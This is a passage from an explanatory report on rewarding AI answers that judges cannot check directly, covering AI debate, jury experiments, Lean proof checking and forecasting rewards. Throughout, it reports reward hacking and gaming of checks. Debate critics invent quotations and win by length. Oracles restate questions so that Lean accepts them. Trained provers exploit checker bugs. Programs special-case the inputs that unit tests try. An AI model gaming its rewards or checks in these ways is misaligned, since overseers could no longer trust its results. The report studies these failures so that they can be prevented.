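Two points is a small gain. The more important result is that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Developers without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so they would not know when to stop training.

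The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. It was now more accurate with a critic than without one, and more accurate still when the proposer could reply to the critic. The reply brought its accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved with a critic alone. The normal judge gained nothing from the reply. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals rarely change a capable judge's verdict, although they measured only verdicts and left open whether rebuttals might help in training.

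With the weakened judge, the critics invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Even with the normal judge, they used bold text and quibbled over wording. In early runs with no word limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length, and accuracy fell sharply. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error.

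Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable in principle. Only the proposer's first answer matters after training, so the critic should attack it as hard as possible, whether or not it is true. This works as long as true answers survive bad objections more often than false answers survive good ones, because the proposer has no incentive to be right if the judge accepts any emphatic objection.

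A further experiment suggests that this difficulty is real. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic in two ways, either to classify solutions as right or wrong or to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately, but it was evidently much slower at learning to convince the judge.

### People and models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the claims in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges picked a claim before reading the debate and again afterwards. The study used 507 human decisions across its experiments. About half the participants started with a mistaken general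 belief about the topic.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Accuracy did not improve among people who heard from a single consultant, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. People who read a debate did better, but they still chose the false claim more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their confidence was informative, since the most confident quarter or so of judgements were right 75% of the time. That figure includes judgements by people who discussed the debate in groups after reading it.

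The comparison between people and models is less clean than the paper's title suggests, because the models probably knew many of the facts from their training. They therefore had less to learn from a debate, and more correct beliefs that it could overturn. When Carro and colleagues instructed models to start from a false belief, the results again varied by model. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%.

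Still, the difference matters because the encouraging result is for human judges, and people are too slow to supply the millions of scores that training may need. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect each generation of AI models to judge the next, while people design the rules and audit the results.

### Cooperation instead of a contest

A debater has to keep defending its answer even after hearing a good reason to abandon it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Two models answer a question separately and exchange arguments. Each then identifies the "crux", the premise or step they disagree about, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree, or after five rounds. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

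The test used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions that one model had answered correctly and the other incorrectly. The judges averaged 19.6% accuracy on their own and 49.2% after a debate, about what they would get by picking at random between the two proposed answers. They averaged 57.0% after reading independent arguments from both models and 62.1% after the cooperative format.

The cooperative result is weak evidence about oversight, however. When the two models agreed, the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the models had almost always settled the answer before the judge was involved. Sometimes they agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". The better model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on average, so a judge who knew which model was better would have done slightly better than the full procedure by always accepting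 its answer.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions honestly, and they did not use the format for training. Training with it would require some addition, because two models rewarded for reaching agreement could agree on anything. A critic rewarded for objecting at least has a reason to break a false consensus.

### What an answer key leaves out

All four experiments needed known answers to show whether the judge had improved. These came from program tests, puzzle solutions, reference answers and claims that the researchers had labelled true or false. Even so, a correct verdict doesn't show that the debate worked as intended, because a critic can win with an invented objection to an answer that happens to be wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most studies test whether the judge rejected a flawed solution, and far fewer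 test whether the judge found the actual flaw.

To test for this, they assembled solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding, law and the constructed language Lojban, and experts marked the errors. One set contains arguments with the right verdict on whether a program is correct but the wrong explanation. A judge who accepts such an argument reaches the right verdict but may learn a habit that fails on harder programs.

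For Question 4, the choice between two research plans, a critic could be useful. It might notice that an experiment has no control group or that a plan depends on an unproven causal claim. An expert can check such points one at a time. Elasky and colleagues suggest this use but did not test it, and we can't tell from their experiments whether the judge would weigh the objections properly. Every ambitious plan has flaws, so a trained critic will find some in both. Unlike a program, which a single failing input proves incorrect, a research plan with a serious weakness may still be the better of the two.

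Carrying out both plans could measure this, but it would be expensive. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose a cheaper test, which treats the verdicts of a stronger AI judge that takes no part in training as correct. This would show whether debate brings a weak judge's verdicts closer to a strong judge's, but it would not reveal errors that both judges make.

Question 5, about duties to people not yet born, is harder still. A critic can improve answers by exposing contradictions and false factual premises, but two consistent positions may remain that differ only in their values. The verdict then reflects the judge's own moral views, and no existing debate experiment shows how to tell whether training has made the answers truer or only closer to that judge's views. Kenton and colleagues warn that plausible but unsound arguments may be much harder to detect on subjective questions than in mathematics.

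### If judges make the same mistakes

Debate was meant to let a judge settle a large question by checking a small part of it, but this gives the debaters some control over which part the judge sees. Suppose people answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly. If a dishonest debater can steer half of its debates towards the 1% they get wrong, the judge will be wrong on the deciding question in about half of the debates. Asking again does not help, because people make the same mistake each time.

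*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the possible causes of such mistakes. Judges whose general view is correct can still get specific claims wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) notes that people who correctly believe masks help against COVID-19 may still misjudge a claim about how cloth masks compare with surgical ones.

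UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers a rule that would make debate tolerate some of these errors. The critic may overrule the human judge on a small share, ε (epsilon), of possible questions, and the proposer wins only if its argument holds up despite any such overruling. If people are wrong on no more than that share, the proposer can no longer win with a false answer by relying on their mistakes.

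The difficulty is choosing ε. A reader of the post objected that nobody can measure the human error rate on questions with no known answers. The reply was that larger teams of experts could sometimes provide better answers for comparison, or that developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little. The second method sets the limit by what still works, without measuring how often people are wrong. Another objection was that the critic might use its whole allowance on the few facts that matter to one question, and so defeat a true answer as well as a false one.

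A simpler proposal is to use several judges. Carro and colleagues describe a theoretical argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Diversity is essential because a majority vote can amplify a bias the judges share. If seven judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 71% of the time. But on a question where a shared bias leaves each judge right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 29% of the time.

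After reading a debate, groups of people who weighted their votes by confidence were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% beforehand. Discussing the debate together did not add to this gain. Increasing a panel of model judges from three to seven did not reliably improve accuracy, and forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach consensus lowered it from 49.0% to 44.0%. In these panels of identical models, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up more often than a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it.

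Discussion did help more varied panels, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Each of these panels had seven judges drawn at random from five different models. The judges also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using different models from that of the backgrounds. The researchers also assigned the claims that the debaters argued for, whereas a system in training could search for whichever false claim the whole panel was most likely to believe.

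## Which questions can proof checkers and other mechanical tests score?

Some answers are easy to check even for a judge who has no idea how to find them. In September 2026, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to find the two factors of RSA-896, a 270-digit number from a set of public challenges. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the work ran on idle GPUs, the processors that also train AI models. Factoring a smaller number from the same set, completed sixteen days earlier, took about 4,900 GPU-days and roughly $414,000 worth of computing, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*.

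Checking the factorization takes one multiplication. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists the two factors, each 135 digits long. Multiplying them by hand would take 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit products, but a computer does this in an instant. Anyone can check the last three digits on paper. The factors end in 919 and 489, 919 × 489 = 449,391, and the challenge number also ends in 391.

A verifier is a program that accepts or rejects answers, and it is sound if it never accepts a wrong one. Rewards from a verifier are called verifiable rewards. DeepSeek's answer key was also a verifier, but somebody had to know each answer beforehand. Multiplying the proposed factors of a number checks them without a key, and this works just as well if the oracle is far better at factoring than any person.

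However, multiplication only settles a claim about one number. Fermat's Last Theorem covers infinitely many: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A single counterexample would refute it, but confirming it takes a proof, since no search could check every case. A computer can check a proof only if someone writes out every step in a formal language.

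### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. The user writes a statement and then a series of instructions, called tactics, each of which replaces the current goal with simpler ones until none remain. In a proof that the square of every even number is even, the first tactic might write the number as 2k, which leaves the goal of showing that (2k)² is even. The second might propose 2k² as half of that square, which leaves the goal of showing that (2k)² = 2 × 2k². The third proves this equation by algebra.

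Lean's elaborator runs the tactics and assembles a complete formal proof, which Lean's kernel then checks against the rules of logic. Niels Voss explains this division in Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), a discussion among Lean users. The elaborator is large and has bugs, but the kernel should reject any faulty proof that results, so only the kernel, which is small, has to be right. Programmers have also written independent kernels in other languages, and Lean's developers (2026) point out that disagreements between kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone.

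Lean also accepts a few statements, called axioms, without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three standard ones, and a command lists the axioms behind any theorem. The list also shows whether the proof contains "sorry", a placeholder for an unproved step.

### From a verdict to a reward

The simplest reward is 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof and 0 otherwise. The training code can then compare several attempts at the same theorem, as DeepSeek's did for mathematics problems. Right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing when answers are short, but a guessed proof will almost never pass.

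Hard theorems cause a different problem, because a group of attempts that all fail teaches the system nothing. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, get more out of each attempt by using Lean's report of where the first error occurred. In a proof that passes, every step scores 1. In a proof that fails, the steps before the first error get one fixed score, and the faulty step and everything after it get another. Later steps count as failures even if Lean reports no error in them, because the model wrote them as a continuation of an invalid argument. Then

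step advantage = step score − share of attempts that succeeded

Suppose the two fixed scores are 0.3 and 0, a five-step proof fails at its third step, and 10% of attempts at the theorem succeed. The first two steps get an advantage of +0.2 and the other three get −0.1. If no attempt succeeded, the values would be +0.3 and 0, so the system would still learn something about how to begin the proof. The training code adds these values to the ordinary advantage for the whole proof.

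The gains were modest. With 64 attempts per problem, one model's success rate on a set of mostly competition problems rose from 56.7% to 59.2%, and another's rose from 57.2% to 57.8%. On university-level problems, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 1.4. The step scores are also a weaker reward than the final verdict. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but a valid step may not advance the proof, so a system could in principle earn credit for adding valid steps that don't help.

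A reward of 0 doesn't mean that a theorem is false, or even that the proof is wrong. Kim and Yun stopped each check after 15 seconds, so a correct proof that took longer to check would have scored 0. Rejecting some correct proofs is tolerable in training because it wastes good answers without rewarding bad ones.

### Two proofs that nobody could check by reading

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into an intensive review, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a version of the proof that a computer can check. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, they took eleven days and produced 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines of code. The agents built on existing Lean libraries, and people gave them a one-line statement of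 the goal and occasional advice about priorities.

The agents reviewed each other's intermediate statements before trying to prove them, and these reviews sometimes failed. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma because it had argued through a case instead of computing it. Another agent did the computation and found a counterexample. If both had missed the error, they would have wasted time, but a sound kernel would still have rejected any proof of the lemma. When an AI judge scores ordinary written proofs, there is no kernel to catch the errors it misses.

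The agents' platform had checked each theorem separately, assuming that the other theorems it relied on were true. The team therefore recompiled the whole proof and ran a tool called comparator. According to Lean's documentation, comparator takes a "challenge" file with the intended statement, a "solution" file with the proof, and a list of permitted axioms. The tool confirmed that the proof established the intended statement using only the three standard axioms.

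Unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians already knew was true, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was unproven until Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof on November 20, 2026. He found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Alpöge said the printed proof would be far too long for any human to check. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he also said he was publishing a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

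The statement, by contrast, is short enough for people to check. The zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs, and the statement is that every input where it equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of ½. People had written this in Lean well before the proof existed, as part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work.

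A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Two of the checkers that accepted it, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false result, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. The checkers worked from an export of the raw proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

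| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Lean | About 13 million | 17 million |
| Was the theorem already known? | Yes, Wiles published a proof in 1995 | No |
| Who compiled the code? | Anthropic's team and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London | Dozens of people |
| Who confirmed the statement? | Anthropic's team, with comparator | The Lean and Mathlib communities, with two independent tools |
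| Which kernels accepted the proof? | Lean's own and one independent kernel | Lean's own and several independent kernels |

The checking was fast. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and that nanoda, another independent kernel, took about 28 minutes on 80. An older version of con-leche returned no result because it did not support one of the proof's constructions. A fourth checker reached its step limit on 5 of the 175,187 files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

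By October 2026 OpenAI had released 722 mathematics manuscripts, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and it later withdrew three over a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide by Buzzard. This count alone is weak evidence, because if the three errors were random and independent, all three papers would have lacked code about one time in six (0.55³ ≈ 0.17). A better reason to trust the code is that Lean rejects a calculation with a wrong sign. But some of the code covers less than the paper does. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reward for "comes with Lean code that passes" would have been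 the same for all 290 theorems.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Lean checks a formal statement, and someone first has to translate the question into one. The extreme value theorem shows how easily this goes wrong. It holds that a continuous function f on a closed and bounded set K of real numbers reaches a maximum somewhere in K, as long as K is not empty. Here are three attempts to state the conclusion:

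| Version | Formal statement, in words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | If K is not empty, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | Faithful |
| B | There is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | False when K is empty, because there is no x to choose |
| C | For every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) | Trivially true, because x can be y itself |

Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. An oracle that tries to prove Version B will always score 0, however good it is at mathematics. Version C is worse for training, because a one-line proof earns full marks without any knowledge of maxima. Buzzard gives a realistic example of Version B's mistake. An obvious way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

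An expert can spot these errors in a statement of a line or two, but some statements depend on many definitions. The AI company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its final statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial definitions carefully. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. It is good evidence against mistakes like Version B, which make a statement unprovable, but much weaker evidence against mistakes like Version C.

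*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) tried to automatically detect formal translations that don't match the original sentence. Its method generates claims that should follow from the original sentence or imply it, then uses Lean to test whether the formal version has the same relationships to those claims. On the paper's own benchmark, the method detected 89.6% of unfaithful translations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of faithful ones. An AI judge that compared the two versions detected 63.3% of unfaithful translations.

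Their theory has a gap because it treats two statements as having the same meaning if Lean's library can prove each from the other. Any two theorems in the library pass that test, including Versions A and C, because Lean can prove either one without using the other. In practice, each search gets only 30 seconds, which presumably stops Lean from proving most of the claims from scratch. The detection rate therefore depends partly on how weak the search is and could change with a stronger prover.

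Another method looks for two different answers to a question that should have one. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of children sharing 12 candies, with 4 for each child, so there must be 3 children. A faulty translation dropped the 4 and required only a number that divides 12, so Lean accepted proofs for both 3 and 6. The researchers trained their system to find such cases by giving it a reward of 1 when one answer passed and 2 when at least two did. This flagged 1.8% of translations by a leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and at least 6.1% of those by several open models. These are minimum figures, because the test misses faulty statements with only one provable answer.

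The safest arrangement is for someone other than the oracle to settle the statement to be proved before the oracle starts work. Rute notes that comparator needs a trusted party to write this statement. That was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had examined. But for a new result in an obscure field, someone has to write the statement and its definitions, and an oracle that writes them itself can choose what it is marked on.

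Translation matters in another way for Question 1, which asks whether a 400-page proof is correct, because an AI translator may fix a mistake while converting the proof into Lean. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) tested seven systems on written proofs to which they had deliberately added errors, such as changing 2x = 14 to 2x = 16 in a solution to 2x + 3 = 17. A faithful translation would keep the error so that Lean could reject it, but all seven systems often restored the original step. A formal version that passes would therefore establish the theorem, even though the written proof might still contain a mistake. That is enough for someone who wants to use the theorem, but not for a referee deciding whether to publish the proof.

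### Answers that repeat the question

A proof needs a complete statement, but many questions ask for an unknown answer. Developers can leave a blank in the formal statement for the oracle to fill in, and then ask it to prove that its answer is right. However, the oracle can fill the blank by restating the question. If the question asks for all real numbers x such that x² = 4, the oracle can answer "the set of all x such that x² = 4". Lean accepts the proof because the answer is true, but the answer doesn't tell the user that x is 2 or −2.

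Lin and colleagues report that this shortcut causes reward hacking in training. Comparing the answer with a known one would prevent this, but would again require an answer key. They instead let their system propose a new answer only when all the existing candidates were whole numbers or finite decimals, and the new one had to be a number too. This rule prevents the shortcut but excludes formulas, sets and other useful answers. For a question such as "Which functions have this property?", no equally simple rule separates a solution from a restatement, so someone would have to specify the form of a useful answer.

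### When the trusted core isn't the whole system

A proof may also depend on software outside the kernel. Lean's native_decide command settles a question by running compiled code and accepting the result as an axiom. This is faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but it requires trusting the compiler as well.

In 2026 the security company Trail of Bits used native_decide to write *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The trick used a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. For a one-byte piece at an astronomically distant position, Lean's logical definition of the function gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Combining the two results "proves" that an empty string is not empty, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and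 listing the axioms exposed the trick at once because native_decide had added a fourth to the standard three.

The kernel can fail as well. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, which exploited a kernel bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, shared by skybrian. The bug worked even against comparator, according to Lean's release notes (2026). The independent kernel nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and a separate one in nanoda. Lean 4.34.0 (2026), released in September, fixed three more kernel errors, all found with help from AI systems.

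People looking for bugs produced these demonstrations, but systems in training can find bugs too. Voss recounts that some proofs in the 2025 paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, a model trained to write Lean, were invalid. They relied on a bug that could insert "sorry" without a warning when a search command failed. An axiom listing would have caught this as well. A training run may check millions of proofs, and if even one exploit earns a reward, the resulting update will make similar attempts more likely.

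Developers can reduce the risk by running several independent kernels, checking the axioms every time, and testing an exported proof in isolation. People disagree about how much risk remains. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* includes a bet that within a year an incorrect Lean proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI systems. Even so, an exploitable bug in a checker is easier to deal with than a bias in human judges, which developers can't patch. Once someone finds the bug, developers can fix it and recheck every earlier proof.

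### What a passing proof leaves unscored

A proof checker would give a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same score as a proof that 7 × 8 = 56. If a question-answering system could choose its own theorems and earned 1 point for each proof, it would do best by proving millions of trivial ones. Someone has to choose which theorems to prove, and that choice depends on what would be useful, surprising or beautiful, none of which appears in the formal statement.

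A passing proof can also be poor mathematics in other ways. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess its Fermat proof, Claude listed many faults. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. The major theorems were special cases that would be of limited use elsewhere, and the published files had no comments. None of this affects the truth of the result, but mathematicians also read proofs for ideas they can use on other problems. A developer could add rewards for shorter or more general proofs. Length is easy to measure, but a short proof can be just as obscure, and rewarding clarity would again require a human or AI judge.

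### Other mechanical tests

Outside formal mathematics, mechanical tests establish less. The table runs roughly from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

| Test | What a pass establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement holds in every case it covers | The translation, or a bug in the checker |
| Direct calculation, such as multiplying factors | This answer meets the stated condition | The condition may not capture what the asker wanted |
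| Game | The player won this game under its rules | The opponent may have been weak, and some of the winning moves may have been bad |
| Unit tests | A program gives the expected output for the inputs tried | Any other input |
| Simulator | A design works in the simulated world | The real world may behave differently |
| Laboratory experiment | Something happened under particular conditions | Chance, faulty measurement, or different conditions elsewhere |

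Unit tests can miss errors. A program that fails on 1% of inputs will pass 34 random tests about 71% of the time (0.99³⁴), and 34 is the average number of tests per problem that Wen and colleagues used as their thorough check. Training can make this worse, because it favours any program that passes, including one that handles the tested inputs as special cases.

Some software can move up the table because it can be proved correct. Lean's developers describe a compression program with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any data, up to a chosen size limit, returns the original, which no set of unit tests could establish. But a program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the same guarantee, so the specification would also have to require that the output usually be smaller. Much of the software people want, such as a pleasant website, has no short formal specification.

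The ranking looks different for an oracle that answers questions about the world. A proof is certain, but only about what follows from its definitions and assumptions. It can't replace an experiment, which measures the thing itself, though with noise. A simulator falls between the two and is fast and cheap enough for training, but an oracle that optimises against it will favour designs that exploit its errors, such as a wing that flies only because the simulator models air slightly wrong.

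Question 3, whether a compound would slow a disease, needs several of these tests. A simulator can estimate whether the compound binds to a protein involved in the disease, and a laboratory can measure its effect on cells. Both give a usable reward, but for a narrower question than Question 3. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate compounds affect the cells, and the laboratory test detects 80% of those but wrongly passes 5% of the others. About 8 effective compounds and 50 ineffective ones will pass, so roughly 86% of the rewards will go to ineffective compounds.

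Repeating the test on the compounds that passed would leave about six good ones and two or three useless ones, provided the errors are random. But a compound that interferes with the measurement, for example by glowing in a test that measures light, will probably pass again. Even a real effect on cells may not help patients, because the compound might break down in the liver, fail to reach the diseased tissue or be toxic at a useful dose. An oracle trained on the cell test would learn to find compounds that change cells in a dish, and rewarding it for being right about patients would require a clinical trial.

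## Can predictions be scored by waiting for the outcome?

A developer can ask an oracle for a prediction, wait for resolution (the moment when the outcome becomes known) and then score it. This works for questions that nobody could judge beforehand, such as the result of a clinical trial, the winner of an election or the next unemployment figures. A judge can look up whether the country went into recession without understanding the oracle's economics, so this reward keeps working however far the oracle gets ahead of its judges.

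A good prediction is usually a probability, but the event either happens or doesn't. If an oracle gives a recession a 30% chance and one follows, that estimate may still have been right, so the reward has to score probabilities.

### Scores that make honesty pay

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, so training uses the negative Brier score as the reward.

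Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7. A forecaster who reports 0.7 scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who reports 0.9 scores 0.01 or 0.81, for an average of 0.25. In general,

expected Brier score = true probability × (1 − true probability) + (report − true probability)²

The first part depends only on how unpredictable the event is. The forecaster controls the second part, which is zero only when the reported probability matches the true probability.

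Some natural-looking penalties don't have this property. Suppose the penalty were the unsquared distance between report and outcome. For an event with a 70% chance of happening, the average penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1. An oracle trained on that penalty would learn to report certainty on every question.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing

A right-or-wrong reward like DeepSeek's gives "I don't know" the same 0 as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns more on average. The system also gains nothing by warning that it is guessing.

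Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence along with each answer, and added a Brier term to the reward:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 or 0, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports exactly that confidence, the average reward is p − p × (1 − p), which is p². A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore gets an average reward of 0.0025 if the model reports 5% confidence, and −0.72 if it reports 90%.

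Deliberately wrong answers given with zero confidence are perfectly calibrated, but they earn 0, and an answer with any chance of being right earns more on average. This would not hold if the Brier term were replaced by the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. An honest 50% answer would then lose 0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer would lose nothing. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward favours both accuracy and honest confidence if the confidence term is a proper scoring rule with suitable limits on its size.

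The new reward was tested on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with questions that required facts from two passages. A third of the questions had one of the two passages removed, and another third had both removed, so the model often lacked the information to answer. Training with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward produced 63.0% accuracy and an average gap of 37 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy. Training with the new reward produced 62.1% accuracy and a gap of 3 points.

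The benefit was smaller on six other sets of questions that the model had not trained on. Ordinary training widened the gap on these questions from 40 points to 46, while the new reward narrowed it to 21. Even then, the model's confidence was a poor guide on unfamiliar material. The experiment also needed an answer key, but for predictions, the outcome of the event can replace it.

### Replaying the news

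Training needs thousands of scores, and waiting a year for each would be impractical. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead used recent events whose outcomes were already known. They started with GLM-4.5-Air, an open model released in July 2025, and 1,028 events from Polymarket, a site where people bet on what will happen. All the events came after the model's release, so it could not have memorised their outcomes.

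Suppose a government must decide on a new tariff by 20 November. The training code might ask for forecasts on 1, 8 and 15 November. On each date, AlphaBet goes through the following steps:

1. The model receives the question, the possible outcomes, the rules for resolving it and a date to treat as today.
2. It searches a news archive that returns only articles dated on or before that day. It can also read whole articles and run short programs, for example to calculate how often similar events have happened.
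3. It reports a probability for each outcome.
4. The training code scores the report against what eventually happened, using the Brier score and a small penalty for badly formatted output.
5. The code compares 16 attempts at the same question and date, and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

The same outcome scores the forecasts from all three dates, even though the right probability may have been 40% on 1 November and 85% two weeks later. In this way the 1,028 events produced 3,965 training tasks.

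Ye and colleagues tested the result on events from March to May 2026. Many questions had more than two possible outcomes, so their version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for every outcome and can be as high as 2. Forecast-Dojo and FutureX are two sets of test questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score, Forecast-Dojo | Brier score, FutureX | Accuracy of top choice, Forecast-Dojo |
|---|---|---|---|
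| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 0.680 | 22.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 0.612 | 41.6% |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 | 47.2% |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 0.497 | 50.0% |

Before training, the model was only slightly better on Forecast-Dojo than a forecaster who treats every outcome as equally likely. Training brought it level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 there, though not on FutureX. It still did worse than the human crowd, which typically gave the actual outcome about 1.5 times the probability AlphaBet did, compared with about 2.1 times before training.

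Using several dates helped most with early forecasts. It improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, but by only 0.017 for those made within three days of the end. A version that carried a notebook of its beliefs from one date to the next did slightly worse than the version without one. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the reward for each forecast did not depend on whether its notes helped later forecasts.

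### Missing evidence and misreported probabilities

A forecaster can score badly because it missed important news or because it drew the wrong probability from the news it found. Ye and colleagues prove that the avoidable part of the expected score splits exactly into these two errors, as long as no information about the outcome leaks in from later dates.

For example, suppose the full archive would justify a forecast of either 90% or 50%, equally often, but the articles that the oracle reads don't reveal which. The best forecast from those articles is 70%. The missing evidence adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected squared error, measured against the full-archive forecast, because 70% is 20 points away from that forecast either way. Reporting 80% instead of 70% adds another 0.1² = 0.01, for a total of 0.05. Comparing 80% directly with 90% and 50% gives the same total, since the average of 0.1²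 and 0.3² is 0.05.

To measure the two errors separately, the researchers saved the articles the model found before and after training, then gave them to models that could not search for more.

| Model making the forecast | Brier score with articles found before training | Brier score with articles found after training |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 |
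| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 |

Every model scored better with the articles AlphaBet found after training than with those it found before, so AlphaBet had learned to search in a way that also helped other models. But the better articles improved scores by at most 0.016, while AlphaBet beat its untrained version by about 0.06 when both used identical articles. Roughly four-fifths of the gain therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities. AlphaBet also beat its untrained version with no articles, which suggests that it had partly learned to make better estimates before seeing any evidence.

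### How a routine calculation causes overconfidence

When DeepSeek's training code compared a group of answers, it divided the differences in their rewards by the rewards' standard deviation. AlphaBet leaves out this division because it would change which predicted probability gets the highest reward.

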